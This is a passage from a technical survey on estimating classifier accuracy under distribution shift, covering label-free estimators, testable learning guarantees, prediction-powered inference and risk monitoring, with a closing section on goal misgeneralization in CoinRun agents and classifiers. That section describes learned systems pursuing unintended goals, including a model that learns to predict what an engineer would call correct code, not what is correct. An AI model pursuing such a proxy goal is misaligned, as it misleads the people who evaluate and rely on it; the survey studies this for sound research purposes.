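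A cutoff is harder to handle when it is so extreme that almost every source example belongs to one class, because the data give little information about which weighted sum is correct. Classifiers that agree on nearly all the source data can then disagree about almost any input far from the center, so the disagreement region becomes too large to be useful.

For this case, the algorithm compares moments, which are averages of products of feature values, such as the average of x₁² or x₁x₂³. If the target's moments match the Gaussian's up to a high enough degree, few target inputs lie far from the center in any direction. The common class is then correct for nearly all target inputs, so the learner can predict it everywhere.

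Moment matching also works for many classes of nonlinear classifiers. The learner fits a polynomial to the source labels and rejects if any target moment differs noticeably from the source's. The proof requires every classifier in the class to lie everywhere between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small on source data. The squared gap is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments. If the moments match, the gap stays small on target data, and the correct classifier remains close to the fitted polynomial.

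The computation required rises steeply with the degree. For 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 and about 47 trillion up to degree 10.

### Accepting small shifts

Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the target inputs follow exactly the same distribution as the source. Real data almost never do, and a tiny difference can have a large effect on moment matching. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution in the source data, so its average fourth power is 3. In the target data, one reading in 10,000 is a recording error with the value 30. These errors add 81 to the average, so the learner rejects, even though they can change accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

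*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first efficient learners that must also accept small shifts. It measures shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. A learner with tolerance θ accepts whenever this distance is at most θ. In the recording-fault example, the distance is about 0.0001.

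The algorithm only checks whether some low-degree polynomial has an average square many times larger on the target data than on the source data, so the moments don't have to match. If it finds such a polynomial, it removes the target inputs on which that polynomial is largest, most of which must be outliers, and checks again. The learner can reject if it has to remove too much of the target data.

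Tolerance loosens the guarantee. When some classifier in the class labels everything correctly, the error after acceptance is at most 2θ + ε. If θ and ε are both 5%, this bound is 15%.

This guarantee still covers only small shifts. If a classifier can tell source patches from target patches 90% of the time, given equal numbers of each, their total variation distance is at least 80%. A new scanner could easily cause a difference of that size. A tolerant learner may accept such data but isn't required to. Goel and colleagues also prove acceptance for some larger shifts, in which no set of inputs becomes more than about twice as common as at the source. That would cover a cancer subtype that goes from 20% of patients to 40%, but not one that goes from 5% to 50%.

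PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, rejects individual inputs instead of the whole target set. A PQ learner outputs a classifier and a selector that determines when the classifier abstains. The selector may reject only a small fraction of source inputs, and only a small fraction of target inputs may be both accepted and misclassified. In the threshold example with 20% of the target inputs in the doubtful region, a PQ learner can abstain on those and label the other 80% correctly. A hospital would probably find this more useful than a refusal to classify anything.

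### When no classifier fits perfectly

Real labels contain errors, and no simple rule fits them exactly. The theory accounts for this with λ, the lowest combined source and target error of any single classifier in the class. Soundness then guarantees an error of at most some multiple of λ, plus ε. Mishra and Liu also add λ to their version of the critic-based bound.

A guarantee that bounds error by a large multiple of λ can be uninformative. The general moment-matching theorem of Klivans and colleagues gives a bound of 32λ + ε, which exceeds 100% once λ is above about 3%. Later work reduced the bound to λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest source error of any classifier in the class.

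Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that even this bound is loose when nothing has shifted. Suppose the target is identical to the source and the best classifier is wrong on 4% of the data. Then λ counts that 4% twice, and the bound is 12% + ε, whereas ordinary learning theory gives 4% + ε.

His alternative compares the learner's classifier h with every candidate f in the class. It requires that

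disagreement of h and f on target inputs ≤ source error of f + ε.

In principle, the learner can check this condition without target labels. Let f be the candidate that attains λ. The target error of h is at most its disagreement with f plus the target error of f. The condition bounds this sum by f's source error plus f's target error plus ε, which equals λ + ε. In the example, the bound falls from 12% to 8%, plus ε.

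The same paper gives the classical bound that the critic-based method resembles:

target error ≤ source error + λ + discrepancy,

where the discrepancy is the largest that any classifier in the class can reach. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound has no λ, because they assume that the true labels are no worse for the model than the critic's.

### Which classes have efficient algorithms

Efficient TDS learners exist for halfspaces, intersections of a few halfspaces and decision trees, when the source inputs are Gaussian or consist of independent, evenly balanced binary features. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extended PQ learning to more classes, including the signs of low-degree polynomials and logical circuits of constant depth, and any PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner. "Efficient" is a loose term here, because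 for halfspaces with arbitrary cutoffs and imperfect labels, the best known running time is the number of features raised to a power that grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the error limit. For an error limit of 0.1, that power is on the order of 100.

Some simple classes have no efficient TDS learner. Klivans and colleagues prove that if class 1 can be any convex region and the source inputs are Gaussian, a TDS learner needs at least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples once the number of features d is large enough. For 1,000 features, this would be about a trillion examples. Ordinary learning of the same class is also slow, but its exponent grows with the square root of d instead of d.

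The assumptions about the source distribution are also hard to drop. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without them TDS learning is exactly as hard as PQ learning, which researchers believe to be intractable even for halfspaces. They avoid this difficulty for halfspaces by letting the learner, before it sees the target data, request labels for inputs of its own choosing. In pathology, those inputs could be artificial combinations of pixels, which a pathologist could hardly label.

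None of these results cover deployed deep networks. Tissue images do not follow a Gaussian distribution, and nobody has shown that the labels a pathologist would give belong to one of the classes above. One could freeze a network and apply a halfspace learner to its internal features, but the guarantee would hold only if those features had a suitable distribution and a single linear rule on them gave nearly correct labels at both hospitals. The color cue in Camelyon17 is a reason to doubt the second condition.

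### A number or a guarantee

The four approaches compare as follows:

| | ATC | ALine | Critic-based bound | TDS learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs besides labeled source data and unlabeled target data | One trained model | Several trained networks or checkpoints | One trained model, with its features or raw scores | A class of classifiers and, usually, a known source distribution |
| Output | An accuracy estimate | An accuracy estimate for each network | An upper limit on the error | A rejection, or a new classifier with an error limit |
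| Main assumption | The two kinds of miscount still cancel at the target | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement | The true labels are no worse for the model than the critic's | One classifier in the class fits both source and target |
| If the assumption is false | The estimate is wrong, without warning | The agreement points may scatter; if they don't, the estimate is wrong without warning | The limit can be too low; unsteady critic training is a partial warning | The learner can accept and exceed its error limit; a poor fit to source labels is a partial warning |
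| Cost | One pass over the data | Training several networks, or saving checkpoints | Training several critics | Moderate for the simplest classes, prohibitive for many others |

The case for guarantees is that accuracy estimates are often too high, as Rosenfeld and Garg found for ATC. If a hospital accepts at most 10% error and gets an estimate of 8%, it cannot tell from that number whether the true error is 8% or 16%. A TDS learner either guarantees that the error is within the 10% limit or rejects, in which case the hospital knows it needs more evidence.

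The guarantee also covers target inputs that nobody anticipated, including ones an adversary chose. The evidence for estimators comes only from the shifts that researchers have tested. When Marchant and colleagues altered images to mislead the critic-based bound, the bound failed more often for all the losses they tested.

The most obvious practical objection is that no guarantee exists for the models people use, whereas ATC runs on any classifier that outputs probabilities. A rejection also gives little information. Five rejections would not help someone choose the best of five networks. The definition also doesn't limit how often a learner may reject. With a single feature, a learner could test whether the target inputs follow the source distribution, reject every target that doesn't, including the harmless one near 0.9, and still satisfy both soundness and completeness. With many features,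 this approach isn't available because the test needs exponentially many examples, but a learner that rejects almost every real dataset would still meet the definition.

Goel and colleagues warn that refusing to predict on some distributions can be unfair if those distributions overlap with minority groups. A clinic whose patients are rare in the source data would have its data rejected most often, and those patients might get no benefit from the model.

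For deep networks, estimators are the better choice today because no method with accept-or-reject guarantees exists for them yet. An evaluator can still reject informally, by declining to report an ALine estimate when the agreement line fits poorly or an importance-weighted estimate when the effective sample size is small. This has no proof of soundness, and its value depends on how often the warning sign has correctly identified bad estimates on other datasets. Where a simple classifier on a few well-understood measurements is good enough, a TDS learner may be worth the loss of accuracy.

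### A change in the labeling rule

Neither approach is reliable if the relationship between inputs and labels changes. Klivans and colleagues prove this for TDS learning by comparing two targets whose inputs both follow the source distribution. The labels follow the source rule in the first target and are all reversed in the second. The learner doesn't see target labels, so the data it receives has the same distribution in both cases. Completeness requires it to accept the first target, so it accepts the second equally often. A classifier wrong on at most 5% of the first target is wrong on at least 95% of the second.

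A more cautious learner would not solve the problem. To reject the second target, it would have to reject data that look exactly like the source, which would violate completeness. Klivans and colleagues call the reversed labels a contrived case.

A milder change is enough to mislead all four methods. In the threshold example, suppose the true source threshold is 0.51, so the learned threshold of 0.5 has a source accuracy of 99%. The new hospital measures the same mix of patients but diagnoses the disease only above 0.7, because its doctors use a stricter definition. The learned threshold is now wrong on every input between 0.5 and 0.7, so its accuracy is 80%. The methods respond as follows:

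- ATC finds the same share of inputs above its confidence threshold as before and estimates 99%.
- ALine also estimates 99%, because every pair of models agrees as often as before.
- The critic's discrepancy is zero, so with the sampling term of 3.4 points from the earlier tumor example, the bound on the error is about 4.4%.
- The TDS learner finds about 4% of the inputs in its disagreement region and accepts, with an error limit of 10%.

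The version of TDS learning that includes λ remains formally correct here. Any threshold between 0.51 and 0.7 has a combined error of 19% on the two hospitals, so λ is 19%. This raises the limit, λ + opt + ε, from 10% to 29%, which is above the true error of 20%. But as Stavropoulos notes, λ cannot generally be estimated without target labels, so the hospital would not know that its limit had risen.

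## Checking an estimate with a small labeled sample

In the last example, a stricter definition of disease cut accuracy from 99% to 80%, and none of the four methods could detect the change. If the new hospital's doctors had diagnosed 40 randomly chosen patients, those labels would probably have revealed it. We would expect the learned threshold to be wrong on about eight of the patients, instead of one or none.

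### What an estimate is worth in labels

The simplest estimate of target accuracy is the share of n randomly chosen, labeled target inputs that the model gets right. If the true accuracy is a, this share has a standard deviation of √(a(1 − a)/n). A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations from its mean, so

expected absolute error ≈ 0.80 × √(a(1 − a)/n).

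At 80% accuracy, the expected error is 5.0 points with 40 labels and 1.3 points with 600. Solving for n gives an estimator's label-equivalent value, which is the number of random labels whose expected error equals the estimator's MAE (written as a fraction):

n ≈ 0.64 × a(1 − a)/MAE².

The table applies this formula to errors from Baek and colleagues' and Lu and colleagues' experiments, and to two averages over seven datasets from Peng and colleagues:

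| Estimator and target data | MAE (points) | Equivalent labels at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ALine-D, eight shifts with a clear line | 1.5 | 450 |
| ATC, re-collected and sketched ImageNet | 2.6 | 150 |
| MDE, seven datasets | 3.1 | 100 |
| Nuclear norm, seven datasets | 5.25 | 37 |
| COTT, new subtypes in Nonliving-26 | 10.5 | 9 |
| ATC, new subtypes in Nonliving-26 | 16.6 | 4 |

At 50% accuracy, each estimator would be worth 56% more labels, because random samples are less precise there.

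An expected sampling error of 5 points and an MAE of 5 points are different kinds of evidence. We know the sampling error before buying any labels, and it is the same for every kind of shift, including a change in the labeling rule. With 40 random labels and 80% accuracy, the measured accuracy will be within about 12 points of the true accuracy 95% of the time. An estimator's MAE is its average error on the datasets researchers tested, and its error on the next dataset could be 1 point or 40.

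### Testing the estimate against the sample

The quickest check is to compute a 95% confidence interval from the labels and see whether the label-free estimate lies inside it. If the model is right on a share p of n labeled inputs, the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

An estimate outside the interval is probably wrong, but the check can miss errors. If the estimate is 90% and the true accuracy is 80%, the check detects the error 56% of the time with 40 labels and 87% with 100. The evaluator should choose the estimator before seeing the labels, because if ten are tried, one may pass by luck.

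### Correcting the estimate

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels to correct the estimate as well as to test it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. To apply it to accuracy, let Y be 1 if the model is right on an input and 0 if it is wrong. Let g be a guess at Y that needs no label, such as the model's confidence, or ATC's verdict (1 above the threshold and 0 below). With N unlabeled and n labeled target inputs,

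estimated accuracy = average of g over the unlabeled inputs + average of (Y − g) over the labeled inputs.

The first term is the ordinary label-free estimate, and the second corrects it by its average error on the labeled inputs. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (Y − g)/n + variance of g/N).

For large enough samples, this interval is valid however bad the guesses are, provided the labeled and unlabeled inputs come from the same distribution. Labeled source inputs don't meet this condition. If g is the model's confidence and we use source labels for the correction, the formula becomes the difference of confidences, which has no such guarantee.

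Bad guesses can make the interval wider than the one from the labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by giving the guesses a weight λ:

estimate = average of Y + λ × (average of g over unlabeled inputs − average of g over labeled inputs).

The best weight is the covariance of Y and g divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of g. Useless guesses get a weight near zero, so in large samples the estimate is never less precise than one based on the labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to model evaluation, notes that the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even when the guesses are biased.

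When unlabeled data are plentiful, the guesses reduce the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between Y and g. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25%, and 0.9 reduces it by 81%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives this rule for planning studies.

This saving depends on whether g identifies which inputs the model gets wrong, so it can differ greatly from the label-equivalent value in the table. ALine gives one number for the whole dataset, so it has no correlation with Y and saves no labels here, however accurate that number is. ATC can save labels even when its overall estimate is far too high.

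### One case from start to report

Suppose a group of hospitals has trained ten networks to detect tumors and uses one that is 95% accurate on source patches. A new hospital wants to use the same network if it is at least 85% accurate there. The new hospital has 10,000 unlabeled patches, ten from each of 1,000 slides. The numbers are invented.

The new hospital uses a different scanner and stain, but its pathologists follow the same grading rules and its mix of patients is similar. The main risk is that the network relies on stain color.

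It helps to run two estimators of different kinds. ATC uses the network's confidence and estimates an accuracy of 88%. ALine-D uses agreement among the ten networks and estimates 76%, with an R² of 0.97 for the agreement line. These estimates lead to opposite decisions. Averaging them would give 82%, but there is no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

**Buy 100 labels.** The hospital picks 100 slides at random and one patch from each. Its pathologists label the patches without seeing the network's predictions. Taking ten patches from each of ten slides would be less work but less informative. If the correlation between errors on the same slide were 0.2, those 100 labels would be worth only about 36 independent ones. The results are:

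| | ATC counts as right | ATC counts as wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network is right | 75 | 4 | 79 |
| Network is wrong | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

The Wilson interval for 79 correct out of 100 is 70% to 86%, which includes ALine-D's estimate but not ATC's.

**Combine the labels with ATC's verdicts.** ATC's estimate was too high, but its verdicts are still informative, because the network was right on 87% of the patches above the threshold and 29% of those below. In the labeled sample, Y and g have a covariance of 0.0706, and g has a variance of 0.1204. The weight is therefore 0.0706/(1.01 × 0.1204), or 0.58, and the estimate is

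0.79 + 0.58 × (0.88 − 0.86) = 0.802.

Its variance is

variance of Y/n + λ² × variance of g × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × covariance/n = 0.00166 + 0.00041 − 0.00082 = 0.00125.

The standard error is 3.5 points, and the 95% interval is 73% to 87%. The interval is 13.9 points wide, compared with 16.0 for the same type of interval from the labels alone. The squared correlation is 0.25, so 100 labels combined with ATC's output give about the same precision as 133 labels alone.

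The report could give the estimate with a range and its assumptions: "Accuracy on this quarter's patches was about 80% (95% interval 73% to 87%), based on 100 randomly chosen patches labeled by our pathologists and ATC's predictions of whether the model was correct on 10,000 patches. This assumes that the pathologists' labels are correct. The estimate applies to later patches only if the scanner, stain and patient mix stay the same."

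The range includes 85%, so the hospital has not shown that the network meets its requirement and should keep a pathologist checking every patch. If the true accuracy is 80%, Chen and colleagues' formula gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of ruling out 85%:

n ≈ 0.16 × (1 − 0.25) × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.05² ≈ 380.

Without ATC's verdicts, the hospital would need about 500.

### Getting more from each label

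Evaluators can also choose which inputs to label, such as those on which two estimators disagree. For example, ATC may count a prediction as right while a second network predicts a different class. Labeling only these inputs would make the model look much worse than it is. *Active Testing* (2021) warns of the same bias when evaluators pick the inputs on which the model is least certain.

One solution is to sample at random within each group and weight the results by the groups' shares of the target data. Suppose the two estimators agree on 85% of inputs, where the model is 96% accurate, and disagree on 15%, where it is 40% accurate. Then

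accuracy = 0.85 × 96% + 0.15 × 40% = 87.6%.

Sampling error is lowest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to the group's share of the inputs times √(a(1 − a)), where a is the accuracy within the group. This puts 69 of 100 labels where the estimators agree and 31 where they disagree. The standard error is then 2.4 points, compared with 3.3 for 100 random labels, and matching it with random sampling would take 188 labels. The accuracies within the groups are unknown at first, so the evaluator has to guess them or label a few inputs from each group. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) describes methods that choose each new input using the labels already collected. The group on which the estimators agree needs labels too, because models can give the same wrong answer.

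Another approach is to train a second classifier, called an audit model, to predict whether the original model is right. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split the target labels into two parts. They use the first part to mark each of the original model's predictions as right or wrong, and train the audit model on these marks. Its inputs can include the image, the original model's confidence and internal features, and the distance from the training data. They use the second part to calibrate sets of candidate labels that contain the correct one 90% of the time.

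Zhou and colleagues tested the audit model on Camelyon17 with 200 to 2,000 target labels, using a mixture of 90% patches from the training hospital and 10% from another. Standard prediction sets reached 90% coverage overall but less on patches where the old model was unreliable. The audit model improved coverage on those patches without making the sets much larger. This mixture is a milder test than data from a new hospital alone, and Zhou and colleagues say that a good audit model can be hard to train with very few labels.

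An audit model's output can also serve as g, but the labels that trained it can't be reused directly for the correction. If half of the labels are used for training, the audit model must explain more than half of the variance in Y to match a plain random sample of all the labels. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes how to train the predictor on the same small labeled set without reserving part of it for training, and reports that this gives narrower intervals than splitting the labels does.

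In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) fit a statistical model of how several classifiers' scores are distributed within each class. The unlabeled data show where the scores cluster, and the labels help identify which cluster belongs to which class. With 20 to 100 labels and 1,000 unlabeled inputs, the error of their performance estimates was 5.1 times lower than with labels alone. Random sampling would need about 26 times as many labels to reduce the error as much. But this method lacks the protection of prediction-powered inference, so if all the classifiers confidently make the same mistake, a few labels may not correct the estimates.

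### Monitoring a deployed model

A model that passes once can get worse later, so hospitals need to repeat the check. But repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If each weekly test uses fresh labels and has a 5% false-alarm rate, a model whose accuracy never changes has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. The user sets a tolerated increase in error, and the monitor raises an alarm when

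lower bound on average target error since deployment > upper bound on source error + tolerance.

If the source error is at most 6.4% and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm sounds once the lower bound passes 11.4%. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit set in advance. The method requires no assumptions about the kind of shift, and the shift can be gradual.

The monitor reacts slowly because it averages the error over all the time since deployment. Suppose the error is 10% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 30%. Even if every error is known, the average takes another 14 weeks to pass 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step, which reduces the influence of old data but allows more false alarms.

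In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) add unlabeled data to this monitor through prediction-powered inference. To keep the guarantee, they choose each step's weight using only earlier data. In one test, they gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, with one labeled and 15 unlabeled images per step. The average error passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800, so the unlabeled images shortened the delay by about a fifth. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the test. The allowed false-alarm probability was 25%, which is probably too high for a hospital.

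The method also works when labels arrive late and in batches, but its alarms are then delayed. If biopsy results take six weeks, an alarm today concerns patches from at least six weeks ago. A label-free estimate can be used in the meantime, for example from the class-by-class estimators that Li and colleagues provide as a monitoring tool called MOVAL. A sudden fall in the estimate would be a good reason to pay for urgent labels, but a steady estimate would not show that the model is still accurate. The hospital can measure the estimator's error on its own data by saving each week's estimate and comparing it with the accuracy calculated from the labels when they arrive.

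Late labels may also be unrepresentative. If only suspicious cases go to biopsy, accuracy on the biopsied cases can differ from accuracy on all cases. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies how to evaluate a model when the source outcomes are available only for selected cases and the inputs have shifted. A hospital can avoid the selection problem by sending a small random sample of all cases to a pathologist.

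### What a reviewer should ask for

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* recommends stating the assumption about the shift, checking whether the available data are enough under that assumption, and collecting target labels if they are not. A reviewer can apply the same order to a label-free accuracy figure and ask for:

- **The assumption.** The report should describe how the new data differ and give evidence that the labeling rule stayed the same, such as a shared grading protocol.
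- **The estimator's record on similar shifts.** This means its largest overestimate on labeled sites or time periods held out from training, as well as its average error. If the estimate is 91% and the worst past overestimate was 8 points, the figure does not support a claim of at least 85%.
- **A second estimate from different evidence.** The report should give both numbers and any warning signs, such as a low R² or a small effective sample size.
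- **A random sample of target labels.** The report should say how many there are, who chose and labeled them, how many patients they come from, and what interval they give.
- **An expiry condition.** The report should name the changes, such as a new scanner, that would require a new check.

If target labels are unavailable, the reviewer should accept the estimate only as a conditional one, such as "91% if the model's confidence is as reliable here as it was at the source hospitals". A high-stakes decision should not depend on that condition alone.

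## Why an accuracy estimate cannot detect goal misgeneralization

A labeled sample can show that a model is 80% accurate, but not which rule the model follows. The model may have learned a goal that matched the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. An accuracy estimate made without target labels cannot reveal this difference, and sometimes even the true accuracy does not.

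### Capable behavior toward the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing a different reward. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has a capability failure instead.

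*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it would do the task well after a little tuning. Its behavior there must also fit a different goal instead of the intended one. A "goal" here is only a task that the behavior accomplishes, so the model doesn't need to represent it internally.

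This definition covers classifiers. Shah and colleagues cite a skin-lesion model that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, and say that its behavior fits the goal of detecting rulers. Langosco and colleagues are more cautious about classifiers, because they find it hard to separate a classifier's abilities from its goal.

### A coin at the end of every level

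*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. In training, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had always earned the same reward.

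An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, and their trained agent got the moved coin on 59.1% of 50,000 levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it on 55.5%. Shah and colleagues tested the agent more directly by making the coin invisible, and its reward was almost the same as before, so it had been collecting coins by accident.

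When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the moved coin much more often, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere in new levels. But a little variety was not enough in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

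### Two rules that fit the same labels

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not distinguished the goal of reaching yellow objects from the goal of reaching diagonal lines.

The same ambiguity can arise in a classifier. Suppose a warehouse trains a network to sort photographed products into two bins. In the source data, every product in bin 1 is a red mug and every product in bin 2 is a blue kettle. The target data also contain blue mugs and red kettles:

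| Target photographs | Number | Bin by color | Bin by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red mugs | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue kettles | 300 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue mugs | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| Red kettles | 200 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the network has learned to sort by color. Its target accuracy is 100% if the warehouse's products are meant to be sorted by color, but 60% if they are meant to be sorted by shape. Garg and colleagues' identifiability result implies that no method can determine which figure is right from the source labels and the target photographs alone.

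Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version for agents. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behavior is best for both goals under every training distribution. If a training method may produce any agent that behaves optimally in such an environment, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, even if all the feedback in training was correct. The theorem does not establish how likely this is, which depends on the rules the training method favors, such as color over shape in the maze.

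The ambiguity can persist even if some source examples distinguish the two goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study training that stops once the agent's average reward is within some tolerance of the best possible. They prove that an agent that always pursues the wrong goal can still meet this standard if the fraction of training situations that distinguish the goals is no larger than the tolerance. In the warehouse example, if 1% of the source products had swapped colors, a network that sorted purely by color would score 99% on validation data.

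One proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the coin then trains on more and more levels where the coin has been moved. With ideal training, this provably prevents goal misgeneralization. Existing versions reduced it in grid-world games but did not always eliminate it. The method also requires that the trainer can create levels that expose the wrong goal and can reward the right behavior in them.

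### What the estimators report

Suppose the color-sorting network was right on every source photograph. Its confidence depends on color, and the reds and blues in the target data look the same as those in the source data. ATC and the difference of confidences therefore both give an accuracy estimate of 100%.

The closest evidence from CoinRun concerns the agent's critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions on 950 images, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage of a level, and the predictions were highest near the end. The critic's predictions therefore did not indicate that the coin was missing.

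Methods based on agreement fail if separately trained networks learn the same rule. Two networks that both sort by color never disagree, so the two-run method and ALine also estimate 100% accuracy. If one of them had learned to sort by shape instead, they would disagree on 40% of the target photographs. The two-run method would then estimate 60% accuracy for both, which would be correct for only one of them, whichever rule the warehouse intended.

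Independent runs often learn the same rule. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behavior with several random seeds. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained pairs of networks on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Even the better network of each pair, picked using target labels, had only 36% accuracy on the worst group, so neither network had learned to rely on the bird.

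An auxiliary task, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, does not help either. Rotation is as easy to predict for a blue mug as for a red one, so accuracy on this task stays the same, and the line fitted between it and accuracy on the main task predicts no drop.

Two of the earlier methods can give a warning, because they search for other rules that fit the source labels. A critic in Rosenfeld and Garg's sense could sort by shape, but only if the features it is given encode shape. It would agree with the network on every source photograph and disagree on 40% of the target photographs, so the upper bound on the error would be at least 40%. A TDS learner whose class contains both rules would reject the target data for any error limit below 80%, because 40% of the photographs lie in the disagreement region. Neither warning means the network is wrong, since the warehouse may have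 wanted the items sorted by color.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, searches for such alternative rules on purpose. It works in two stages:

1. Train one network with several heads. Every head must predict the source labels correctly, but a penalty makes the heads' predictions on unlabeled target data as independent of each other as possible.
2. Label a few target inputs on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets the most right.

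The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much knowing one prediction reduces uncertainty about the other. Rewarding disagreement would not work, because one head could reverse the other's answers on the target while still relying on the same feature. In the warehouse, the mutual information is 0.69 for two heads that both sort by color, whether or not one of them reverses its answers, and 0.02 for one color head and one shape head.

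On the altered Waterbirds data, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble. But the chosen head doesn't always perform well, and its worst-group accuracy on the standard version of CelebA was only 55%.

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun with a proprietary algorithm. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins but received no reward there. The algorithm then produced two candidate goals, one matching "reach the end" and the other "get the coin". A human could look at an example image for each and choose between them. The resulting agents did as follows:

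| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the candidate that a human chose | 71.7% |

The best agent relied on a human's choice, which supplied only one bit of information but identified the intended goal. The paper's claim that the method uses no new reward information in the new environment is therefore misleading for this agent. Even with that information, the agent missed the coin on 28% of levels, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", claims too much.

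The agent that averaged the two goals did better than the standard agent, without information about which goal was right, because it could often get the coin and then continue to the end. A classifier can't put a blue mug in both bins. It could pass the mug to a person, as Shah and colleagues suggest for inputs on which the models in an ensemble disagree, but then someone in the warehouse would have to check 40% of the products by hand.

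Deliberate disagreement can also be uninformative. *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains ensembles in a similar way, warns that a badly chosen unlabeled dataset can introduce a new shortcut. If the target photographs come from a different camera, two heads can both sort by color and disagree based on the camera's tint. The evaluator would then see plenty of disagreement but learn nothing about color and shape.

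### Labels that settle the question

One correctly labeled blue mug is enough to choose between the color head and the shape head. In a similar test by Lee and colleagues, each input joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and one label was enough to find the better head.

Labeling a random sample is less efficient when revealing inputs are rare. If 1% of the target products have swapped colors, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. The heads would disagree on about 100 of 10,000 photographs, so an evaluator who has trained them can label some of those instead.

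If the target data contain no blue mugs or red kettles, labeling examples can't distinguish the two rules. Heads that follow those rules won't disagree, and the network is 100% accurate under either. The evaluator then has to create a revealing case, as Shah and colleagues did by hiding the coin. Recoloring a mug in a photograph and checking whether the prediction changes would show whether the network relies on color. This needs no target labels, but the evaluator has to suspect color and know that it shouldn't matter.

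Labels can also be wrong in the cases that matter. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether computer code is correct. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, the labels fit both "the code is correct" and "the engineer would call it correct". If the target data includes programs with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, an evaluator using the engineer's labels would score the second rule at 100% on those programs and the first at 0%. Collecting more labels from the same engineer would make this wrong result look more certain.

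### Low accuracy and the wrong goal

Accuracy and goals can come apart in several ways. Suppose the warehouse wants products sorted by shape:

| What happened | Target data | True accuracy | Similar case in CoinRun |
|---|---|---|---|
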